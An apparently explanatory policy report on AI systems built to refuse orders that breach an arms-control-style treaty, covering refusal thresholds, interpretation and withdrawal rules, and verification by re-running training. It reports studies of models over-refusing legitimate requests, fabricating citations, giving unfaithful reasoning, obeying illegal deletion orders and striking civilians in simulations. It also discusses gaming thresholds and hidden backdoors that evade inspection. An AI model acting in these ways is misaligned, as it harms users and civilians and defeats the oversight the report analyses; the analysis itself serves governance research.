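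4. **Compare the risk with the threshold.** Under the wide reading, helping is a breach only if the navy uses the method for a large training run, which the system considers 30% likely. The risk is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%.
5. **Refuse or proceed.** Since 6% is below 10%, the system helps. If the request had come from an office that runs a large training cluster, the 30% might have been 90%. The risk would then have been 18%, and the system would have refused.

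Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the treaty, an arbitral body or some other text could define the acceptable risk. Using the same figure for every clause would be a poor choice, because the parties might want a system to refuse at a 1% risk of helping to make a biological weapon, but few governments would accept that much caution about data compression.

A threshold for single orders also does little to limit the total risk. If the navy made twelve separate requests, each with a 6% risk, the chance of at least one breach would be about 52%. An agent might also learn to seek plans just under the threshold. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find all sorts of new hacks, some beyond human comprehension. A system told to get as much as it lawfully can out of a slow link would have a similar incentive.

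Bias is most likely to enter at the third step, when the agent ranks the readings. Models often tell users what they seem to want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a treaty-following agent could adopt a strained reading of the law, or assume unlikely facts, because the result suited its government. Leader's and Follower's agents might then read the same clause in opposite ways, and someone would have to settle the dispute.

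The written reasoning may not reveal this, because models can give reasons that differ from whatever produced their answer. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties instead test the agents on many cases until both accept the answers, whatever the reasoning behind them. They compare the agents to human judges, whose minds nobody can read either and whom people assess partly by their consistency. The comparison helps up to a point, but human judges probably understand legal concepts much as the drafters did, and a model may not. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models are not yet fit to interpret the law in judges' chambers, where there is usually more time to decide than in a command centre.

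Going through all five steps for every order would also be slow and expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that an agent could rely on a rough sense of when an order needs a closer look, reuse stored reasoning from similar cases, or ask a specialised legal agent. People do much the same, and few consult a lawyer about routine work. But if the agent misses an issue at the first step, it never performs the other four.

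### How many refusals would be mistaken

Even an accurate check can block more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose a government gives its systems 1,000 orders, 980 of them lawful and 20 that would breach the treaty. The table compares a strict check with a more lenient one.

| | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches caught | 95% | 90% |
| Lawful orders wrongly refused | 5% | 1% |
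| Breaches blocked, out of 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Lawful orders blocked, out of 980 | 49 | about 10 |
| Share of refusals that are mistaken | 72% | about 35% |

The strict check is right about 95% of the time, but 72% of its refusals are mistaken. Lawful orders outnumber breaches 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many mistaken refusals. The mistaken share rises when fewer orders would breach the treaty. If only 2 of the 1,000 orders would, it would be about 96%. A government that means to comply would therefore find that almost all the orders its systems refused were lawful, and its officials would soon stop taking the refusals seriously.

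Moving to the lenient check lets through one more breach and about 39 more lawful orders. This looks like a good trade for most clauses, and it lowers p in the test for joining. It does not look like a good trade for the clause on biological weapons, because a single breach could kill a great many people.

Human review would help in quiet times. The strict check refuses 68 of every 1,000 orders, few enough for a ministry's lawyers to read, and they could release most of the 49 refused orders that are lawful. In a crisis, the lawyers might not have time.

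### A cyber operation claimed as self-defence

Suppose hackers working from Follower's territory break into the networks of several hospitals in Leader. An officer in Leader orders an AI system to cut the power to the district where the hackers work, and says this is self-defence. The fourth clause of the sample core forbids helping either party to disable the other's power systems unless the two are at war.

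As written, the clause has no exception for self-defence, so the system should refuse. Leader's negotiators would probably have asked for such an exception, because Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves every state's right to defend itself against an armed attack, and few governments would give that up. With it, the system would have to decide whether breaking into a hospital network counts as an armed attack, whether Follower was responsible for the hackers, and whether cutting off a district's power is necessary and proportionate. It would get most of the facts for these decisions from the officer giving the order.

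Current models may be bad at exceptions of this kind. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations from seven families to help users get around rules they had good reason to break. The rules were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with why the rule might not bind, but they tended to decline anyway. The study's rules were not military orders, but a system with the same habit might acknowledge Leader's right to self-defence and still refuse to help Leader use it.

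When officers claim self-defence, breaches are probably more common than in the earlier calculation, because the claim is an obvious excuse, and the check is probably less accurate, because whether the order is lawful depends on disputed facts. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 such orders would breach the treaty, and that the check catches 70% of breaches and wrongly refuses 20% of lawful orders. It would block 140 breaches and 160 lawful acts of self-defence, so 53% of its refusals would be mistaken. Leader would resent these mistaken refusals, while Follower would fear the 60 breaches that the check missed.

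A better clause would depend less on the facts. The parties could forbid attacks on hospital systems whatever the justification, because most governments have little reason to want such attacks. For power and water, the system could refer a claim of self-defence to a named senior official, who would have to sign a statement of the facts before the system went ahead. This gives Follower less protection, but it makes one person answerable for the claim, and the system no longer has to make a judgement it is badly placed to make.

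### Whether models can do the legal work

The best-known test of models on international law took place in the Philip C. Jessup competition, in which law students argue an invented dispute between states. For *GenAI as an International Lawyer*, Charlotin and Ridi (2025) had two models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, write ten complete memorials, the long written arguments that teams submit, with as little human intervention as possible. The organisers mixed these with the students' entries, and the judges did not know which were which. ILSA's *Upcoming Webinar* (2025), a notice from the student association that runs the competition, called the results "surprisingly competitive". The models' memorials consistently received average to superior scores, and a few came close to full marks, but the judges also found factual errors, invented citations and superficial legal analysis.

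Writing a memorial means arguing for one side, but a treaty-following agent has to decide which side is right. Skill at writing memorials could even be a disadvantage here, because a model that can argue well for either state can also write a convincing excuse for a breach.

Deeks and Hollis (2025), in *Large Language Models and International Law*, tested something closer to the work an agent would have to do. They asked ChatGPT, with information up to July 2024, and Meta AI about customary law. Both handled the broad questions well. For example, both answered that custom does not forbid the death penalty, and ChatGPT explained why the states that still use it are more than a few persistent objectors.

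One of the harder questions, which applies directly to the hospital hackers, is when a state is responsible for a group it supports. ChatGPT correctly described two tests from international courts, one requiring "effective control" of the group's actions and the other only "overall control". It then listed ten states in the Global South as accepting the general principle. When Deeks and Hollis asked for sources, it gave only one for all ten, a report on violence and discrimination against gay and transgender people in Africa that mentioned effective control once. Meta AI cited a judgment of the International Court of Justice that does not exist.

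ChatGPT could still describe the textbook method for identifying customary international law, but Deeks and Hollis concluded that it had only simulated the analysis. In a treaty check, an agent could similarly record all five steps correctly without having carried them out.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) found a more encouraging pattern. They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges, and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. Maas and Olasunkanmi add that sympathy for the defendant did not affect them, which made the model more like law students than like the judges. States might well prefer an agent that sticks to the text and earlier rulings, at least when the facts are clear.

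Newer models have overtaken all the models in these three experiments. Lawfare reports that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. The older models' invented citations are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The gap between the method a model describes and the one it uses may last longer. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research in which larger and more capable reasoning models gave less faithful accounts of their reasoning on many tasks.

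### Knowing the law and keeping it

Models answer questions about the law of war fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, US rules of engagement and US military ethics rules. One question described an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer allowed it only if the harm was not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The models were better at identifying relevant facts than at weighing competing values, which an agent has to do in the third and fourth steps of its check.

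Each question had only three options, so a model could get a third of the questions right by guessing. Johns and colleagues chose smaller models because armed forces may want to run them on equipment in the field. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, are no longer current.

A model that can state a rule can still break it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acting for states in 90 simulated multi-turn crises. All three broke the rule against targeting civilian objects, including GPT-4o, which had tied for first place in Johns and colleagues' test. Breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on, with a score for expected civilian casualties rising from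 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Drinkall used three commercial models, all now out of date, that nobody had trained to follow a treaty. The result still suggests that testing an agent's legal knowledge is not enough to certify that it will follow a treaty. Inspectors would need to watch it act through a long crisis, because a short test would have missed the later turns, when the models accepted the most harm.

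Whether a model refuses an illegal order from the person in charge probably depends more on what its developer wanted than on how capable it is. In *I must delete the evidence*, each model received the chief executive's orders ten times. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Grok-4 refused half the time. OpenAI's o3 refused in fewer than ten words. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 refused every time, although Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024 and is older than several of the models that obeyed.

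### Soldiers and the duty to refuse

A commander could accept all of this and still object that an army cannot rely on a system that may refuse in war. Some builders of military AI agree. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) complain that today's models refuse many legitimate military questions, and they want closed military models that never refuse. A policy of "any lawful use" is more moderate because it at least excludes unlawful orders.

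Johns and colleagues' results only partly support the commander. Fifteen of their 21 models refused nothing, and the model that refused most often, Qwen 3 Next 80B, refused 1.7% of the questions. The researchers counted anything other than a clear choice of answer as a refusal, so some of these may have been formatting errors. But the refusals tended to come on questions where refusing could do harm, such as when troops may open fire. Words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to set off safety training meant for civilians. Lawfare's report points out that a weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target could endanger the allied troops who depend on it.

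The usual reply is that armies already rely on people who may refuse orders. Soldiers have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court does not accept superior orders as a defence for carrying one out. After border police killed villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956, an Israeli military court said that a black flag flies above such an order as a warning. Armies have had this duty for decades and can still fight. A government that accepts it for its soldiers can hardly claim that any refusal at all makes a force useless.

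The comparison supports a narrower kind of refusal than the priority rule requires. Soldiers must generally obey an order whose legality is merely doubtful, whereas the agent in the earlier example would refuse an order with an 18% chance of being a breach. An order to send two megabits per second down a link limited to one would also not be manifestly unlawful in the sense that applies to soldiers. To match the soldier's duty, the parties could raise the threshold for refusal during an armed conflict, so that the agent refused only obvious breaches of the most important clauses. This would block fewer lawful orders, but also fewer breaches, when both governments would be most tempted to commit them.

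Soldiers also make mistakes independently, so if one wrongly refuses an order, another can usually take over. Thousands of copies of the same model are likely to refuse the same order for the same reason, and an enemy who discovered what triggered the refusal could try to cause it, for instance by making a military target look like a hospital. Armed forces could reduce this danger by using several different models, but each would need its own training on the common core.

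An AI system may also know less about a target than a soldier on the scene. The police at Kafr Qasim could see that they were shooting at unarmed people coming home from work. A system in a command centre may have only the coordinates and description that an officer typed in. A poor description could lead it to refuse a lawful strike, and a false one could lead it to help with a massacre.

Soldiers can go to prison for obeying a criminal order or for disobeying a lawful one, so they have a personal reason to judge orders correctly. An AI agent does not face prison for either mistake. *Superintelligence and Law* leaves open whether researchers can build agents that regard the law as a duty rather than only behaving as if they did. If they cannot, the parties would be relying on trained habits, and a government can retrain a model far more easily than it can change its soldiers' consciences.

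Governments may worry most about where the rules come from. A soldier who refuses an order usually answers to the courts of the same country, under rules its government accepted. A treaty-following agent would also apply rules its government had accepted, but Leader's generals would know that Follower had helped write them and might have a say in how they were interpreted.

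## Deciding who interprets the rules, and when a state may suspend or leave them

An AI system that refuses to breach a treaty has to interpret the treaty whenever an order might conflict with it, but its interpretation need not be final. Leader and Follower could give final authority to each state's own systems, to each government, to a joint commission, or to arbiters whose rulings every system must consult. They also have to agree on how the treaty can be changed and how a party can leave it, since a government that keeps losing disputes over interpretation will start looking for a way to leave.

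### AI systems as interpreters

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contain the usual rules for interpreting a treaty. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also considers later agreements between the parties, their practice in applying the treaty, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still unclear or the result is absurd, negotiating records can settle it. The United States never ratified the Convention, but Maas and Olasunkanmi note in *Treaty-Following AI* that the State Department has several times treated it as a statement of customary law. Rival states could therefore probably agree to start from these rules.

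Maas and Olasunkanmi find nothing in the Convention that prevents an AI system from applying the rules to its own conduct. Evidence is a bigger problem, because a system that considers how the parties have applied a treaty relies on records that somebody could fake. They cite 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a collection of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A state could use the same method to spread false accounts of how its rival had read a clause. Leader and Follower could prevent much of this by letting their systems take evidence of practice only from an archive that both governments had signed.

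Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest treating the systems' own past decisions as evidence of practice. Each system might make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year, which could help keep interpretations stable. But the state that ran more systems would produce more of the precedents, so Leader might end up shaping the treaty's meaning.

### One clause, two readings

Suppose a laboratory in each state has a model exactly at the agreed size limit and wants to train it further on difficult problems. The first clause of the sample core forbids helping anyone train a model above the limit without approval. In Leader's language, the word for "train" covers every stage of training. Follower's version uses a technical term that its engineers apply only to the first long run, in which a model learns to predict text. Leader's system therefore refuses to help its laboratory and Follower's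 system helps, even though neither has a hidden instruction or a national bias.

Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, both language versions normally have equal authority. An interpreter should presume that they mean the same thing and, if they seem to differ, choose the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. This favours Leader's reading, because later training can add a great deal to a model's abilities. Maas and Olasunkanmi think several language versions might even make interpretation more stable, since a system could compare them. But Follower's system might detect no ambiguity in its own version and so never check the other. It would be safer for the parties to define "train" in the treaty as any computation that changes a model's weights, since Article 31 allows them to give a word a special meaning.

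Domestic law could also make the two readings differ. In some states, a treaty has no domestic effect until the legislature passes a statute to implement it. If Follower's statute prohibited only models "substantially" above the limit, and its developers trained their systems on the statute, those systems would allow a small excess that Leader's would refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that systems in such states could still refer to the treaty itself.

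Better drafting would do less to stop an AI agent from favouring its own state. Government lawyers often choose the defensible reading that suits their government best, and Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that never did this. They think the parties might accept minor differences in interpretation. That is reasonable for a rule about how to warn users of dangerous chemicals. With a size limit, each side would probably answer the other's lenient reading with one of its own, and the limit in practice would rise without anyone amending the text.

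### Governments, commissions and arbiters

States would find it easiest to accept rules that each government interprets for itself. Leader's lawyers would send the country's AI systems an official reading of each disputed clause, so no foreigner could block an order by reinterpreting the rules. But Follower would then have only as much protection as Leader's lawyers chose to give it. The arrangement would be somewhat better if a reading had no effect until the other party had received a copy, because Follower could then object or adopt the same reading itself.

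A joint commission would have to agree on each interpretation before either state's systems used it. The founding agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) similarly reserves authoritative interpretation to a body of member governments. But as Maas and Olasunkanmi point out, the WTO's dispute panels and Appellate Body came to do much of the interpreting. The United States, which complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers, blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals. If a commission cannot agree, judges may end up interpreting the rules, and a powerful state may then prevent them from hearing cases.

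With only two members, the commission could easily deadlock, so the treaty needs to specify what the AI systems do until the deadlock is resolved. If they refuse disputed orders, the state that wants the stricter reading has no reason to compromise, and if they obey, the other state has none. For biological weapons, the stricter reading should apply for as long as the disagreement lasts. For data compression and other ordinary work, it could lapse after 60 days unless the commission or an arbiter confirmed it.

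If states cannot agree on what a rule means, arbiters could decide and give both states' systems the same answer. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that an arbitral body also rule on hypothetical cases. This would suit military AI, because a government could ask whether a type of operation was lawful without revealing that it was planning one. The parties could also test their own systems on the same cases and correct any that gave a different answer from the arbitral body's.

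Arbiters may gradually move away from what the parties intended. The United States already makes this complaint about the WTO's permanent staff. *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), from the Office of the US Trade Representative, accuses them of pursuing their own agenda and suggests guidance telling them not to interpret members' obligations. Leader and Follower could limit the risk by naming one arbiter each, choosing a third together, and keeping the power to overrule any decision by agreement. A state that lost would still be bound by the ruling until it could persuade its rival to change it. This is probably as much outside authority as either would accept.

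### Getting an amendment into deployed models

Systems can apply a change to the signed annex the next time they look up the text. Each state has to retrain its models to change a prohibition in the weights, then test them and replace every copy in service. A copy on a submarine or an isolated military network might keep the old rule for months. An amendment to such a prohibition therefore needs two dates, one on which the new rule becomes law and a later one by which every old copy must be out of service.

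Either government could block an amendment by refusing to sign it, and Trump's June directive suggests that the United States would insist on this power. A few states can also block agreement in larger groups. In November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), US and Russian opposition prevented the Geneva talks from producing a mandate for a treaty. An amendment can also stall after a government signs it, if a developer delays the retraining or a ministry never installs the new model.

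A veto over amendments normally preserves the existing bargain, but a fixed limit on computation gets weaker every year as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves each year. After three years, a training run at the limit would achieve what once took eight times as much computation. A state that wanted looser rules would only have to keep vetoing amendments. The parties could reverse this advantage by scheduling a yearly cut in the limit that goes ahead unless both sign a decision to postpone it.

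Members of the International Whaling Commission can change some rules by a three-quarters vote, but a government that objects in time is exempt from the change. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales. This opt-out lets most members adopt a change that others reject, but it would not help Leader and Follower, because neither would accept a lower limit that did not apply to the other.

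### Reservations and derogations

A state can sometimes limit its obligations when it joins by making a reservation, which excludes or changes some provisions for that state. Maas and Olasunkanmi see no technical obstacle to this, as long as each AI system can identify which version applies to its government. Politically, however, a reservation to the common core reduces what the other states get in return. In a treaty between two states, a reservation is in effect a request to renegotiate. Larger groups of states could allow reservations on how systems warn users but forbid them on weapons and the size limit.

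Derogation allows a state to suspend some of its obligations temporarily in an emergency. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) is a useful model. A government may derogate when an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why. It may never suspend certain provisions, including the ban on torture.

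Leader and Follower could copy this structure. Either state could suspend the rule on power and water systems for 30 days after a serious attack, but never the rules on biological or nuclear weapons. Its AI systems would keep refusing to break the rule until they received a declaration signed by the head of government, with a copy sent to the other state. Governments fear that AI systems will refuse orders in a crisis, and this would help because a signature takes minutes. It would also give governments a tempting excuse to set the rule aside, and the parties would have to decide whether anyone could question the declaration.

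### The dispute over self-judging exceptions

Trade lawyers have argued over a similar question for decades. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must fall within a listed category, such as measures taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". The text clearly gives the state some discretion, but members disagree about how far the exception is self-judging, meaning how far a state may decide for itself whether it is entitled to use it.

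The WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a case brought by Ukraine, gave the first panel ruling on whether a WTO panel can review measures that a state defends on security grounds. From 2016, Russia had required Ukrainian goods travelling by road and rail to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic to enter its territory through Belarus, and had banned the transit of some goods altogether. Russia argued that these were security measures that the panel had no power to review. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, supported Russia on this point. USTR's *Third Party Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2018) argued that invoking Article XXI, the security exception, was self-judging and "not subject to review".

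The panel disagreed, and divided the decision between the state and the judges. A state generally decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith, so it cannot relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. It also has wide discretion over which measures are necessary. Judges can decide whether there is a war or an international emergency, because that is a question of fact. The panel refused to treat Article XXI as "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". Russia still won, because the panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014.

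The panel based part of its reasoning on American records. In 1947, the US delegation that was drafting the exception had split over the same issue. Some members wanted each state to interpret the exception alone, while others feared that governments would abuse that power and wreck the agreement, and the second group won a vote. An American delegate later told the other negotiators that an exception for any measure related to security "would permit anything under the sun".

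None of this persuaded the US government. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Calls WTO National Security Ruling 'Seriously Flawed'* (2019) reports that the government also called the ruling "unpersuasive". In March 2026, USTR asked WTO members to adopt an interpretation of the security exception under which each state would decide whether its action was necessary and whether the required circumstances existed. A panel would only note that the state had invoked the exception. USTR argued that litigation was futile because no government would withdraw a measure it considered necessary for its security, whatever a panel found.

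That is probably true of the gravest measures, but other states can still learn from a ruling whether a partner is using the exception honestly. Accounts also differ on how much support the American position has. USTR says that many members have expressed similar views over the years, while *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the United States as largely alone. The WTO panel found no common understanding among members, but noted that most past uses of the war and emergency provision had concerned armed conflict or an acute crisis. That restraint is mildly encouraging for drafters, though it developed when members were unsure whether judges could review their claims.

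A compromise would let the state decide but make it compensate states harmed by its decision. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) notes that the Biden administration's version, from December 2024, left room for "rebalancing". A state that lost trade because of another's security measure could not call the measure a violation, but could seek compensation. The Trump administration's paper does not mention rebalancing. The idea is as old as the treaty. In 1947, the American delegate said that a member harmed by a security measure should be able to seek some kind of redress.

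A shared specification could make the redress automatic. If Leader declared that its security required it to suspend a clause, Follower's systems would stop applying that clause at the same moment. No foreign judge would review Leader's decision, but Leader would lose the clause's protection for as long as it used the exception. The parties would have to exclude clauses on biological weapons from this arrangement, because releasing Follower's systems as well would only increase the danger.

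### Leaving the nuclear and landmine treaties

A state that wants to be permanently free of the rules can withdraw from them. The best precedents for security treaties are Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* sets out Article 20.

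| | Nuclear treaty, Article X | Landmine treaty, Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Three months | Six months |
| Who receives it | All parties and the UN Security Council | All parties, the treaty's depositary and the UN Security Council |
| Reasons | Extraordinary events that have jeopardised the country's supreme interests | A full explanation |
| If the state is at war | No special rule | Withdrawal waits until the conflict ends |

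North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that it needed only one more day. Other governments disputed this, and many still have not settled whether North Korea is legally a party. Drafters should therefore state that a suspended notice lapses, and that a state that still wants to leave must give new notice and wait the full period.

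The landmine treaty has lost more members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left because of the threat from Russia, which never joined. Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026, and 162 members remain, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five were at peace and could use the ordinary withdrawal procedure. CTV News' *Landmine ban treaty facing ‘greatest test’* (2026) reported that a landmine monitoring group called the withdrawals part of the treaty's "greatest test".

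Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was instead suspending the treaty under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Its foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen Russia's mass use of mines when Ukraine joined, and that the treaty now restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence (quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) describes the motive as reciprocity, since Ukraine was following a rule that its enemy ignored.

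The legal case against Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty is strong. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention is irrelevant because the convention does not cover armed conflict. The landmine treaty's text, published by the UN's mine action service (UNMAS), also commits parties "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other parties later concluded that the treaty does not permit suspension, but Ukraine still describes it as suspended.

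The rule for states at war is meant to keep the ban in force when armies most want to break it. Ukraine's conduct suggests that a government fighting for survival may not obey such a rule. The rule also gives a worried state a reason to leave while it is still at peace, which may have encouraged some of the five to do so. For Leader and Follower, it would make sense to forbid suspending or leaving the clauses about biological and nuclear weapons during a war. For the other clauses, a limited right to suspend would probably keep more of the agreement in force than a prohibition that one side ignored.

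### Why notice works differently for software

Notice of withdrawal gives the other parties time to respond. A state leaving a weapons treaty usually needs time too, for example to enrich uranium or restart a landmine factory. But an AI developer might remove a set of refusals from an existing model in weeks, and installing the new version might take an afternoon. A state could have the replacement ready before it gave notice.

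The following timeline assumes that Leader has a new government, that the treaty requires six months' notice, and that training and testing a replacement takes just over five weeks. The dates and details are invented.

| Date in 2030 | Event | Leader's systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Leader gives notice and states its reasons | Still refuse breaches |
| 8 March | The joint commission discusses changes that might keep Leader in | Still refuse breaches |
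| 15 March | Leader declares that it is training a replacement without the common core | Still refuse breaches |
| 22 April | The replacement is ready, but Leader may not use it yet | Still refuse breaches |
| 3 June | An official asks for help with an oversized training run | Refuse, because the treaty is still in force |
| 1 September | Withdrawal takes effect | Leader installs the replacement |

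If Leader follows this schedule, Follower has 184 days to negotiate, strengthen its defences and train a replacement of its own. Without that replacement, Follower's systems might keep refusing to help with oversized models after Leader's systems have stopped refusing.

Suppose instead that Leader secretly installs its replacement on 22 April. For the next 132 days, its officials have a system that will help them break the treaty, while Follower's systems still refuse. This cuts Follower's useful warning from 184 days to 52. If Leader trained the replacement before 1 March and installed it that day, Follower would have no useful warning, and a longer notice period would only extend Leader's advantage.

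Notice therefore has little value unless Follower can see when Leader changes a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the code and weights in use match those that inspectors tested. The treaty should also let a state that has given notice train a replacement, provided it declares the work and keeps the new model out of service. Banning all preparation would leave the state without suitable systems when it became free to use them, and would encourage it to prepare in secret.

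### How an exit right affects the decision to join

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner set out the standard theory of escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). They argued that governments sign trade agreements without knowing how much domestic pressure they will later face to break them. A clause that allows temporary escape makes an agreement easier to reach and helps it survive when that pressure is high. But governments must have to give something up to use the clause, or they would use it whenever they liked.

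An invented example shows why it matters how much a state must give up to suspend a rule. Leader would gain 20 by breaking a rule in an ordinary year and 80 in a crisis. If it breaks the rule without permission, the treaty collapses and Leader loses future cooperation worth 60. With no escape clause, Leader complies in ordinary years but destroys the treaty in the first crisis. Suppose the treaty instead lets Leader suspend the rule if it gives up benefits worth 40. Leader still complies in ordinary years, and in a crisis it suspends the rule because it would rather lose 40 than 60, so the treaty survives. Leader would suspend the rule even in ordinary years if it had to give up less than 20, and would break the rule in a crisis if suspending it meant giving up more than 60.

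Laurence Helfer extended this reasoning to complete withdrawal in *Exiting Treaties* (2005). He described exit clauses as a kind of insurance that encourages states to join and to accept deeper commitments, since they can leave if the bargain turns out badly. Once the treaty is in force, however, an easy exit makes every promise less reliable, and a powerful member can threaten to leave to get its way. The WTO panel's account of the GATT fits Helfer's point about joining, as the panel said that members had considered exceptions and escape clauses necessary for the widest possible acceptance of the agreement.

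Both effects appear in the test for joining. An exit right lowers c, the state's loss when a rule blocks something it values, because the state can leave instead of bearing that loss indefinitely. It also lowers q, the state's confidence in its rival, because the rival can leave too. Suppose that an exit right cuts c from 300 to 150 and reduces Follower's confidence in Leader from 0.3 to 0.2.

| | No exit right | Exit right |
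|---|---|---|
| Follower's expected benefits | 0.3 × 100 + 5 = 35 | 0.2 × 100 + 5 = 25 |
| Follower's expected costs | 0.1 × 300 + 10 = 40 | 0.1 × 150 + 10 = 25 |
| Follower's decision | Refuse | Indifferent |
| Confidence Leader needs | Above 0.875 | Above 0.5 |

The exit right reduces each state's expected losses by 15. Follower is better off with it as long as its confidence in Leader falls by less than 0.15. Leader gains less from Follower's restraint, so it is better off with the exit right as long as its confidence in Follower falls by less than 0.375. Leader is therefore likely to want an easier exit than Follower does, and Follower could ask for longer notice in return.

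Assuming that c halves may also be too optimistic. A right to leave in six months does not help a commander whose system refuses an order tonight. It mainly helps a government stuck with a policy it dislikes, while urgent cases need a derogation or a security exception. If longer notice meant c fell only to 200, but visible model changes kept Follower's confidence at 0.27, its expected benefits would be 32 and its costs 30. Follower would then join, but a further drop in confidence of just over 0.02 would make it refuse.

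## Showing that every party's systems follow the same rules

In the last example, Follower refused after a slight fall in its confidence that Leader would keep the rules. Follower has good reason to be this sensitive. A state that keeps the rules alone bears the full cost of the agreement, 40 in the test for joining, and gets only the side benefits of 5, so it does worse than one that never joined. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, adds that one state's restraint may do little to reduce a danger if its rival carries on.

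Each state also has to trust that the common text and the models contain no hidden bias towards any country. Models can favour particular countries without anyone intending it, and a government could introduce such a bias deliberately. Follower would want evidence that Leader's systems refuse Leader's own officials as readily as anyone else.

The RAND paper divides the inspectors' work into checking the systems a state has declared and making sure it has no others. The easiest place to start checking the declared systems is the rules themselves.

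### Publishing the text and the system prompts

Each government could publish the common core, its national layer and the system prompts that its AI systems run with. The other party and independent researchers could then look for clauses that favour one side, without needing to see a model's weights or enter a data centre. The prompts matter because an instruction to treat every defence ministry order as already approved could undo much of a system's training.

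Publication gives Follower no evidence that Leader trained its systems on the published text, or that the published prompts are the ones in use. Some prompts will also be secret, since a military planning system's prompt may reveal what the military is planning. Scher and Thiergart describe a technique called cryptographic escrow that would help. Leader would hand over an encrypted copy of every prompt at the start and unlock a particular one later if a dispute required it. Leader could not rewrite the prompt in the meantime without the inspectors noticing.

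### Re-running part of the training

To find out whether Leader trained on the core, inspectors could repeat some of the training. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals, with a record of the data and code used in between. The inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, start from the copy saved at the beginning of each, repeat the recorded steps and see whether they arrived at the next copy. If they did, the record would probably be accurate. The inspectors could then read it to check that the developer had used the core properly and had not taught the model to obey a hidden password.

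The record is essential because examining the finished model reveals too little about how it was trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that statistical tests cannot reliably determine whether a particular item was in the training data.

Inspectors may miss a backdoor even when the record is accurate. Scher and Thiergart expected them to catch only obvious ones this way, and the RAND paper lists detecting data and code designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. Inspectors would also need access to the weights, code and data, which are most of what a developer keeps secret. Scher and Thiergart suggested doing the work in a data centre that both governments trusted, perhaps in a neutral country. Both governments would have to be satisfied that no company in the supply chain had tampered with the chips, which might take years of collaboration.

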